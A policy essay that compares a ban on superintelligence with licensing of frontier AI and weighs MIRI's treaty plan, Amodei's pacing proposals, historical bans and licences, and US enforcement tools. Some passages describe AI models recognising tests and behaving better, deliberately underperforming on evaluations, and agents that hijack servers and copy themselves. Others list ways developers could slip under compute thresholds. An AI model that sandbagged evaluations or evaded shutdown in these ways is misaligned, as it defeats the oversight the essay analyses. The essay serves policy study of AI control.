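A training licence that no company can yet obtain has the same immediate effect as a ban, because nobody may build the system. The two differ later, when somebody has to decide whether the danger has passed. A ban is the safer rule for superintelligence as long as no regulator can reliably tell a safe system from a catastrophic one. A licence makes more sense for today's leading models, because regulators can already test them for some specific dangers and a ban would give up their benefits. A law can combine the two, as in one of the most detailed plans for a worldwide ban.

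### Where a ban shades into a licence

The plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect that superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that member countries forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold. Nobody could train another model like the Chinese DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, but people could keep using existing models.

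MIRI's proposed ban could be lifted, on terms that might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. A very strict licensing authority could ask an applicant for much the same evidence.

A prohibition and a licence give the decision to different people. Officials decide on licences, one system at a time. Lifting a statutory ban takes a vote in the legislature. Under MIRI's plan, an executive council that starts with only the United States and China would decide whether to lift the ban, a single decision much larger than any one licence.

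Legislatures also debate and vote in public. A licensing authority would have to keep much of an application secret to protect the company's methods and avoid helping attackers, so outsiders could seldom check whether it had decided well. A council of two governments might be just as secretive, so a ban is more open than licensing only if a legislature controls it.

A ban stays in force if the regulator does nothing, but whether a licensing law still holds developers back depends on how it is worded. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could start selling a new medicine 60 days after applying unless the government objected. Congress reversed this in 1962, and companies have had to wait for approval ever since. An AI law with the 1938 rule would offer little protection if the regulator had too few staff to read the applications in time.

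### The case for a prohibition

MIRI's researchers favour a ban because they think no regulator could judge an application to build superintelligence. They write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". Developers also can't reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so Scher and colleagues want the limit set well below the level they consider dangerous. They want it to apply before training, because once a dangerous system exists, governments also have to control how people run it, which takes much more intrusive measures.

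They concede that a ban is not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, and that theirs would give up useful abilities, but they argue that the risk is large enough to justify it. Many experts, they write, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, while the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, go further, as they think licensing could do harm. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports their view that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what dangers a model will pose. Companies might then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

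The lack of a reliable safety test is the best argument for a ban, but a conditional ban needs such a test too, because somebody has to judge when its conditions are met. Even so, a ban keeps dangerous systems from being built while researchers look for a test. The argument is much weaker for today's models, which a regulator can test for specific dangers such as hacking.

A ban may also be easier to defend against lobbying. A company would have to persuade legislators to change the law, whereas under a licence it can argue for an exception with every application, and each approval becomes a precedent for the next. However, a ban has this advantage only if people can tell what it covers, and neither the American list of precursor traits nor the British definition gives a measurable limit.

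A compute limit is measurable but goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need even approval. MIRI would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, though its researchers admit that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. So even a ban needs a regulator to keep revising the limit.

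Chesterman, a law professor, grants that a prohibition offers "moral clarity" but doubts it would stop the technology from spreading, since the work may move underground or abroad. He places licensing between an outright ban and relying on developers to give AI good values.

### The case for a licence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the government to regulate leading AI models much as it regulates cars, aircraft and medicines, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold. Testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei would limit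 this power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

Amodei argues mainly that regulation should adapt as the technology develops. In 2023 and 2024, he says, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure rules first. He now wants binding tests, and perhaps much stricter rules if AI comes to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". His argument supports having a regulator that can change its requirements quickly, but it doesn't justify waiting for clear evidence of each danger, because he himself believes policy is already at least a year behind the technology.

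A licence also preserves more of AI's benefits. Amodei expects AI to speed up medical research enormously, and a regulator could approve a model that helped with this if it passed the tests. MIRI's plan would preserve only some of these benefits, by exempting AI for specific safe uses such as self-driving cars and letting people keep using existing general models.

Licensing would also build expertise, because examiners would learn how tests go wrong as they tested more models. A country that banned all such work for 20 years might have few people left who could judge whether to end the ban, unless it paid for safety research in the meantime.

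Supporters also expect a licensing law to pass sooner than a ban, since companies and their allies in Congress would have to concede less. Events have not yet confirmed this, as Congress still has not created the licensing agency that Altman asked senators for in May 2023. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes American legislation as largely stalled, although the Democrats could push a bill through the new Congress even though the White House may not welcome it. Rules for testing and disclosure are the most likely to pass soon, and a later Congress could turn them into a licensing requirement.

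Amodei's June proposal is weaker than his comparison with aviation suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. Amodei would give the government the power to block a model, so if officials did nothing after the tests, the company could apparently release it.

### How mistakes add up: an illustrative example

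A regulator that is usually right will still make mistakes if it decides often enough. Let c be the share of applications that are for catastrophic systems, m the share of those that the regulator wrongly approves, and n the number of applications. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of approving at least one catastrophic system is

P = 1 − (1 − c × m)^n

If 1 per cent of applications are for catastrophic systems and the regulator wrongly approves 20 per cent of those, each application carries a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophic approval. Over 50 applications, the chance of at least one such approval is about 9.5 per cent. The inputs are invented, and the table shows how the result changes with them.

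| Catastrophic share of applications | Share of those that the regulator approves | Number of applications | Chance of at least one catastrophic approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 50 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 50 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 20% | 200 | 33.0% |
| 5% | 20% | 50 | 39.5% |
| 1% | 49%, because a refused developer can apply twice more | 50 | 21.7% |

The last row assumes that each review carries a new risk of the same mistake. A regulator should therefore require a refused developer to show what it has changed before it can reapply.

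In practice, a regulator's mistakes would probably not be independent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the standard test can't detect the danger, and that otherwise it catches every case. The chance of at least one catastrophic approval over 50 applications falls to 7.9 per cent, but if the test did have this flaw, the regulator would keep approving dangerous systems until one did serious harm.

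Under a ban, the risk comes from evasion instead. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody secretly builds a superintelligence in the time the regulator would have taken to handle 50 applications, and a 50 per cent chance that the system would be catastrophic. The 50 per cent is much higher than the 1 per cent for licence applications because an evader would be building the most dangerous kind of system without outside checks. The risk of catastrophe is then 5 per cent, about half the risk under a licence. If the chance of evasion is 30 per cent, the risk rises to 15 per cent, which is higher than under a licence. The two risks are equal when the chance of evasion is about 19 per cent.

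Developers can also evade a licence. If the chance of this is 5 per cent, and evasion again carries a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk under the licence rises from 9.5 to 11.8 per cent. The ban is then safer unless the chance that a developer evades it exceeds about 24 per cent.

Risk also accumulates under a ban. A 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophic evasion comes to 9.6 per cent over ten years, about the same as the risk from the 50 applications in the first row. The accumulated risk from repeated approvals is therefore a reason to prefer a ban only if a country can keep evasion rare for as long as the ban lasts. Nobody has good estimates of the evasion rate or the regulator's error rate, and the calculation leaves out the benefits of the systems that would be licensed.

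### Two bans: human cloning and biological weapons

Bans on human reproductive cloning appear to have held. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Britain made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned human embryo in a woman, and dozens of other countries also passed bans. The US Congress never passed one, and the United Nations declaration of 2005 is not binding. Even so, nobody has proved that they produced a cloned child. A company called Clonaid claimed to have done so in 2002 but offered no evidence.

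Several circumstances made Britain's ban on cloning people much easier to maintain. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so trying the same with humans would have meant a horrifying number of failures. Infertile couples had better options, and no army or large company stood to gain from cloning people. Legislators could also forbid a single physical act and leave related research legal. In 2004 the country's fertility regulator licensed a team in Newcastle to clone human embryos for research, so the ban worked alongside a licence for a closely related act.

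A ban on superintelligence would have almost none of the cloning ban's advantages. Superintelligence's builders expect enormous profits and power, and training has no single step comparable to placing an embryo in a womb. The cloning ban is therefore good evidence that countries can agree on a red line, but it gives little reason to think they would keep to one when demand is strong.

The ban on biological weapons faced more determined opposition, and a superpower broke it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The United States had given up its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed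 contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. It has still had some success, in that no government now admits to having biological weapons. This is partly because generals have never found them very reliable, since a germ cloud drifts with the wind and can infect the side that released it.

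A ban on superintelligence would be easier to inspect than the Biological Weapons Convention in one respect, because training a leading model still takes thousands of specialised chips, whereas anthrax can be grown in a few rooms. But the convention bans agents and quantities that have no peaceful justification, and a company building superintelligence would always have one, such as curing cancer. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly continued its weapons programme. A country could likewise sign an AI ban to keep its rivals from competing and then carry on in secret, which is why both MIRI's plan and ControlAI's draft provide for inspections.

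### Two licences: medicines and nuclear reactors

The licensing of medicines shows how much can depend on one stubborn official. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the government's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate. The company could start selling the drug if she did not respond within 60 days, so she repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete, which restarted the clock. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children around the world but never went on general sale in the United States.

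Regulators have also approved drugs they should not have. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Tens of millions of people had taken it by then. The harm was serious, but Merck could withdraw the drug and doctors could switch patients to another. If regulators mistakenly approved a catastrophic AI system, there might be no chance to withdraw it.

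Drug trials are also more trustworthy than AI tests. Companies try a medicine on a few volunteers before they give it to thousands. An AI model can sometimes recognise a test and may behave better during it, which a medicine can't do. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation. An AI model would be obsolete long before then, so an AI regulator would have to work far faster with much weaker science.

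Nuclear licensing is closer to what people have proposed for AI. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, much like separate licences for training and release. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, largely because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Licensing did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the plant's containment building, a standard safety requirement, kept in most of the radioactive material.

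When the reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar conflict of interest in America by putting its AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business.

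A licensing requirement can also work almost like a ban. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand for electricity were partly to blame, but slow and unpredictable licensing added to the costs. Supporters of an AI ban might welcome a similar outcome, but anyone who wants AI for medical research would have reason to worry.

The comparison with reactors fails because AI models are less predictable. Engineers can calculate how hot a reactor core will get if a pump fails, and the design stays much the same for decades. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for a large AI model, which its developer may also change every few weeks. Unlike a damaged reactor, which stays in one place, a model can also run anywhere that someone has copied it.

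### Pacing as a third option

Many people at AI companies now favour "pacing", which means slowing development enough for safety work to keep up. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

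Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI backed the effort and said that AI progress might one day become so fast that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the groundwork has to be laid before an emergency, because companies and governments that wait for one will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

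The companies want outside help because none of them wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Every AI company might prefer that they all slow down, yet each gains customers by continuing to race.

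Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into a plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Companies would keep training models but would take time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would check that they had. He wrote that some of the coordination would need government support because it is legally difficult. Competition law, for example, restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

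In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two and they used it well.

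Altman agreed with him, but the two governments that matter most did not. According to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused to slow down, and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes binding rules. Companies would have to assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successors, with only narrow exceptions for safety and alignment tests, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (NTV, 2026). Authorities could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed set limits without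 matching safeguards, according to the Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026).

With that last power, pacing becomes much more like licensing and has the same weakness. Someone still has to judge whether the safeguards match the capabilities, and if the regulator does nothing, training will presumably continue.

Anthropic has started doing some of this voluntarily. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and plans to try a waiting period of 14 days, rather than 60 to 90. A shorter wait is to be expected in a prisoner's dilemma, since a company can accept a long one far more easily if the law makes its rivals wait too.

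Critics doubt the plan is strict enough. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks it would still let progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams. Mowshowitz supports most of it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but he can't see how the law would stop a company from gaming its own risk reports. He also says evaluators are not yet getting the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

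Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, rejects pacing. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he argues that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" because the companies would still build a system that nobody can control. He also argues that a ban is narrower, since it would stop only superintelligence, whereas pacing slows everything at the frontier. That is the aim, but ControlAI's British draft is less narrow, because it would make training any leading general-purpose model very risky for a developer. ControlAI has also shared a draft bill with both parties in the US Congress.

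"Nothing" is too strong, because if researchers use an extra year to find a way to detect deception in AI models, the systems built afterwards will be safer. Even MIRI's researchers accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough and want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades. But Miotti is right that pacing sets no point at which development must stop. Pacing could achieve most of what a ban would, with much smaller drawbacks, if making superintelligence safe takes two more years of work, but if it takes twenty, Amodei's extra year or two would mostly postpone the danger.

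## How would a ban be enforced inside one country?

A ban is safer than a licence only if few developers get away with breaking it. American officials would have a good chance of spotting a secret training run as large as those behind today's leading models, but a poor chance of spotting one just above 10^25 operations, the threshold for the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. After finding a suspicious project, they would have to show what its system can do, stop the project and prosecute the people responsible. Existing law helps a little with each of these steps.

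| Step | What the United States has now | What would need new law |
|---|---|---|
| Find large training runs | State disclosure rules, electricity records, satellite images | A chip register, compulsory reports from data centres and cloud companies, routine inspections |
| Judge what a system can do | Tests that developers agree to | Compulsory access to models, and measurable limits |
| Stop a system | Export controls and court orders | A direct power to order a shutdown |
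| Punish those responsible | Laws against hacking, fraud and illegal exports | An offence of building a forbidden system |

The AI pause, the strictest part of Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban, would start immediately, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Its main enforcer, the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, would still be hiring, so there might be no one ready to enforce the pause unless another agency stepped in.

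### Finding a large training run

Engineers often measure computing capacity in H100s, after a chip that Nvidia announced in 2022. In training, one H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. A developer in no hurry could do the same work in a year with about 800 chips.

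Electricity use reveals projects that run many chips at once, but not those that use fewer chips for longer. Each H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. Ten thousand of them need 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes, but 800 need only 1.1 megawatts, which is less than many ordinary factories use.

The biggest training runs are much harder to hide than smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Doing that in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100 chips and 200 megawatts of power. A site of that size needs building permits, a large grid connection and cooling equipment. The cooling equipment is visible in satellite images, which Epoch already uses to estimate the capacity of large data centres. But a data centre training a model looks much the same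 from above as one answering customers' questions.

A chip register would be more useful against smaller projects. Owners would report each chip's serial number and location, and every sale. The United States has no such register for AI chips, but it has one for dangerous radioactive sources, and companies must report any transfer of these by the end of the next working day. AI chips suit a register fairly well because a few companies design most of them and very few factories can make them. The main difficulty would be the chips that companies have already bought. If owners registered 99 per cent of two million H100s, the 20,000 unregistered chips could perform 10^25 operations in about two weeks.

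Data-centre operators could also report what they run. Sanders's data-centre bill, which Congress has not passed, would require the Energy Department to publish detailed quarterly reports on each AI data centre, with inspection and subpoena powers to check the data, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A 29-day training run could start and finish between two quarterly reports, so operators would have to keep logs for inspectors to read later. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

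A developer can also rent chips from a cloud company. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report their large training runs, but the rule had not taken effect when Biden left office. A domestic ban would need similar checks on American customers. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses, and for how long, without reading the customer's data, but it can't see the customer's accounts with other cloud companies. Somebody who rented 1,000 chips from each of ten companies under ten names would look like ten medium-sized firms unless a regulator compared the records. Banks have the same problem with customers who split up large cash deposits to avoid a reporting requirement, which is a crime under American law.

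Inspectors could settle many doubtful cases by reading the logs on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, and an AI regulator could do the same at the largest data centres. It would also need surprise visits, because it could not base inspectors in every building with room for 800 chips. The Supreme Court decided in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, although they can get one without evidence of a particular violation. AI inspectors would probably need the same kind of warrant.

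### A threshold that has to keep falling

MIRI's researchers cite a threefold fall each year in the compute needed for a given ability, and some other recent estimates are nearer sixfold. If the requirement falls r-fold each year, the time it takes to fall k-fold is

t = ln(k) ÷ ln(r)

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it drops to a tenth of today's amount after about 2.1 years, or about 1.3 years if it falls sixfold. The table applies both rates to a model that needs 10^25 operations today.

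| Years from now | Compute at a threefold rate | H100s for a 29-day run | Compute at a sixfold rate | H100s for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10,000 | 10^25 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3,300 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 280 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 370 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 46 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 41 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 1 or 2 |

The five-year figures assume that progress continues at the same rate. A ban might well slow it, because researchers need large experiments to find and check better methods. The rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, but its range was 5 to 14 months, which means a fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold each year. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued that most of the past efficiency gains came from changes that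 help much more at large scale. If they are right, a small secret project would benefit less than the table suggests.

To keep up with threefold yearly progress, the AI secretary would have to cut the American bill's threshold by two-thirds every year. After three years it would be about 3.7 × 10^23 operations. At $2 an hour for each chip, a run of that size costs about $500,000, compared with $14 million for a run of 10^25. Many universities and start-ups could afford the smaller run, so the number of developers a regulator has to watch might soon grow from a few dozen to hundreds or thousands. A compute threshold can therefore delay evasion by several years, but it can't support a permanent ban unless surveillance keeps expanding.

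### What a training threshold misses

A developer can keep each training run below the limit and still produce a model whose total training exceeds it. After the main run, companies now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. A company could stop its main run at 9 × 10^24 operations and add 4 × 10^24 in a later project. The law should therefore count all the training behind a model, including training by earlier developers. It would also need a rule for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, because the small model gains some of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation.

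Computation at run time does not count as training. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. Chips work less efficiently when generating text than when training. If each H100 performs 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would produce five million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A company that had to stop training could use the same hardware to run these agents on AI research. Aguirre's proposed limit for running systems, 10^20 operations a second, would not prevent this, because reaching it would take 250,000 H100s even at their faster training speed. Under the American bill, preventing this would depend on the separate ban on systems that automate AI research.

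Developers can also divide one training run among several sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using chips on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the bill's threshold. Connections between distant sites are slow, so the method needs special techniques and tends to waste computing power. But if a developer spread 10,000 chips evenly over ten sites, each site would draw only 1.4 megawatts. Rules for large buildings would not cover sites that small, but a chip register might.

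### Judging what a system can do

The permanent parts of the American bill depend on a system's abilities, so inspectors can use a compute count only to decide where to look. Under Trump's June executive order, the government can test leading models before release only with their developers' consent.

Officials can measure some AI abilities well. The Persuasion essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. If that is accurate, the government can test hacking ability directly, but it has no comparable test of whether a system could disempower humanity.

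Compulsory testing would need a new law, and Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 comes closest to providing one. The bill's text on congress.wiki also provides for blind evaluations and recommended containment protocols. The testing programme would help Congress judge whether controlled systems could reach superintelligence or exceed human oversight. Congress could use the results to set measurable limits, which the Sanders bill lacks. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary lists a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Inspectors would need a much more precise definition, because many ordinary agents already rewrite their own notes and instructions.

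Inspectors would also have to guard against cheating. A company whose managers might go to prison has a strong reason to train its model to fail the tests, and a capable model might underperform even without such training. Inspectors would therefore need the model's weights and permission to fine-tune it, since a little extra training on the relevant tasks can often bring out a hidden ability. Research plans and internal messages may also show, more clearly than any test, what the company thought it was building.

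### Stopping a running system

The US government has already used export law to force a company to switch off leading models. After Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, in June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using either model. Persuasion says this forced Anthropic to disable both. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a company that can't check every customer's nationality may have to cut off everyone. This stopped public use quickly and needed no new statute, but a rule about who may use a model doesn't require its developer to delete the weights or stop its American staff from using them.

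A ban would need a more direct power, such as the shutdown orders in the Sanders bill and the AI Kill Switch Act. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January unless they pass first.

In Britain, Sobel's earlier "kill switch" amendment set such a high threshold that ministers could seldom have used it. For example, it would almost certainly not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they came nowhere near upending international stability. An emergency power should have a lower threshold than a permanent ban, because switching off a model for a week does far less harm than outlawing it. There is no known report that the amendment became law.

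How quickly a regulator can act matters as much as the threshold. OpenAI's alarm took eight days to go off during the Hugging Face attack, and an official who then had to win a court case would have lost more time. American mining law offers a better model. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out of a mine immediately, and the owner can challenge the order afterwards. An AI regulator could have the same power, with a judge reviewing each order within a few days to stop officials from using it to punish a company they disliked.

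Cutting off the electricity is a cruder option. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, including data centres that draw 75 megawatts or more, to have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. Legislators wrote the law for power shortages, but it shows that a remote switch is practical. The operator would also have to turn off the site's backup generators.

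Measures aimed at a developer don't work on copies of a model outside the developer's control. The weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Officials who supervised the destruction of a superintelligence could confirm only that the copies they knew about were gone. If a model had spread to hacked servers, officials could do what the FBI did in 2021, when agents with a judge's permission deleted hackers' tools from hundreds of American servers. Unlike those tools, which stayed where the hackers had put them, a capable AI agent might move to other servers.

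### Prison sentences and the nuclear comparison

The American bill would punish both open breaches of the pause or the ban and attempts to get around them. The maximum sentence would be 20 years in prison, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* calls "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". That is true of one American nuclear offence but not of the main one.

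| Offence | Required state of mind | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to develop, make or possess an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme | Wilful or knowing | Up to 20 years |
| Dealing in plutonium or enriched uranium, or running a reactor, without a licence | Wilful | Up to 10 years, or life if the aim is to harm the United States or help another country |
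| Breaking certain provisions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Reckless | Up to 20 years |

The AI penalty is lighter than the one for building a bomb, but it could fall on people who never meant to break the law, because it covers recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway. Few people could build an atomic weapon without knowing it, but a laboratory might produce a forbidden AI system while trying to make a better programming assistant, so requiring proof of knowledge would let many AI developers escape conviction. However, recklessness is a harsh standard for a limit that nobody can measure, and it might lead managers to avoid running tests in case they revealed a forbidden ability.

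Tom's Guide describes the people at risk of prosecution as certain company decision-makers and individuals unaffiliated with a company. An ordinary engineer who followed instructions would apparently be at less risk, which is sensible because prosecutors would need engineers to testify against their managers.

### Dissolving companies and barring executives

The bill's "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. States charter most American companies, and a state's attorney general can already ask a court to dissolve one that has seriously abused its charter. The federal government would need a new law to do this to AI companies.

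Shutting down a company is hard to reverse, which makes it a hard penalty to use. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save its employees' jobs. Regulators have since been reluctant to shut down large companies. A 1992 law lets them close a bank convicted of money laundering, but when TD Bank's American business pleaded guilty to a laundering conspiracy in 2024, they capped its growth instead. The bank also paid about $3 billion in penalties.

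Dissolving Google would shut down email and search services that billions of people use, so its managers might not believe the threat. They would have more reason to fear losing their federal authorisation to work on advanced AI, another penalty that Tom's Guide reports. The government could also seize the intellectual property and assets connected with a violation. Without seizure, a dissolved company's model might go to its creditors, and the penalty would only change who owns it.

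An industry ban targets individuals instead of companies, and regulators can usually impose one on weaker evidence than a criminal court requires. American banking regulators can bar someone from working at any bank, and the FDA bars people from working for drug companies if they have been convicted of certain crimes related to drug approval. A ten-year ban would be severe in AI because much of what a researcher knows goes out of date within a few years. Any ban would also have to define the AI industry carefully, since hospitals, banks and carmakers now employ AI engineers.

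### Protecting whistleblowers

Staff may be the best source of evidence about a project too small for satellites or electricity records to reveal. But whistleblowing becomes less reliable if AI tools let smaller teams do the same work. For example, if each member of a secret team had a hypothetical 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent with 200 people and 18 per cent with 20.

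Some AI researchers are willing to speak against their employers' interests. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, were among those who publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times. But reporting a crime at work is riskier than signing a statement. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids retaliation against safety staff who report catastrophic risks and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, proposed federal protection for AI workers the same year.

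A person who reports an illegal training run may have worked on it, so whistleblowers under a ban would need protection from prosecution as well as from dismissal. Under American competition law, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to come forward can escape prosecution. An AI law could include the same exemption, which would also make it harder for people in a secret project to trust one another.

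### Limits on research

MIRI's plan would restrict research into better training methods, since these undermine any compute limit. A government could try to do this by limiting experiments, withdrawing funding or preventing publication.

A compute threshold already limits the largest experiments. Governments can also withdraw public money fairly easily, as the United States did from 2014 to 2017 for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. But private companies pay for most of the leading work on AI, so the same measure would mainly affect universities.

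Secrecy would be much more controversial. American nuclear law restricts information about the design of atomic weapons from the moment it is created, even if its creator has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used this law to get a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case about six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere.

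Training methods would be harder still to keep secret. A useful improvement may take only a few lines of code, and several groups can discover it independently. The same improvement may make both a translation program and a dangerous model cheaper to train, so officials could not treat every improvement as weapons research. A secrecy law would affect academics more than the leading companies, which already keep many of their methods secret. Academics also find many of the faults in the companies' safety claims. Limits on experiments would do less damage than limits on publication.

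### Challenges in the American courts

AI companies would almost certainly sue before the government prosecuted anyone, and ask judges to suspend the law during the case. The Supreme Court restricted nationwide injunctions in 2025, so a judge would probably protect only the companies that sued. But only a handful of companies train the largest models, and all of them could sue.

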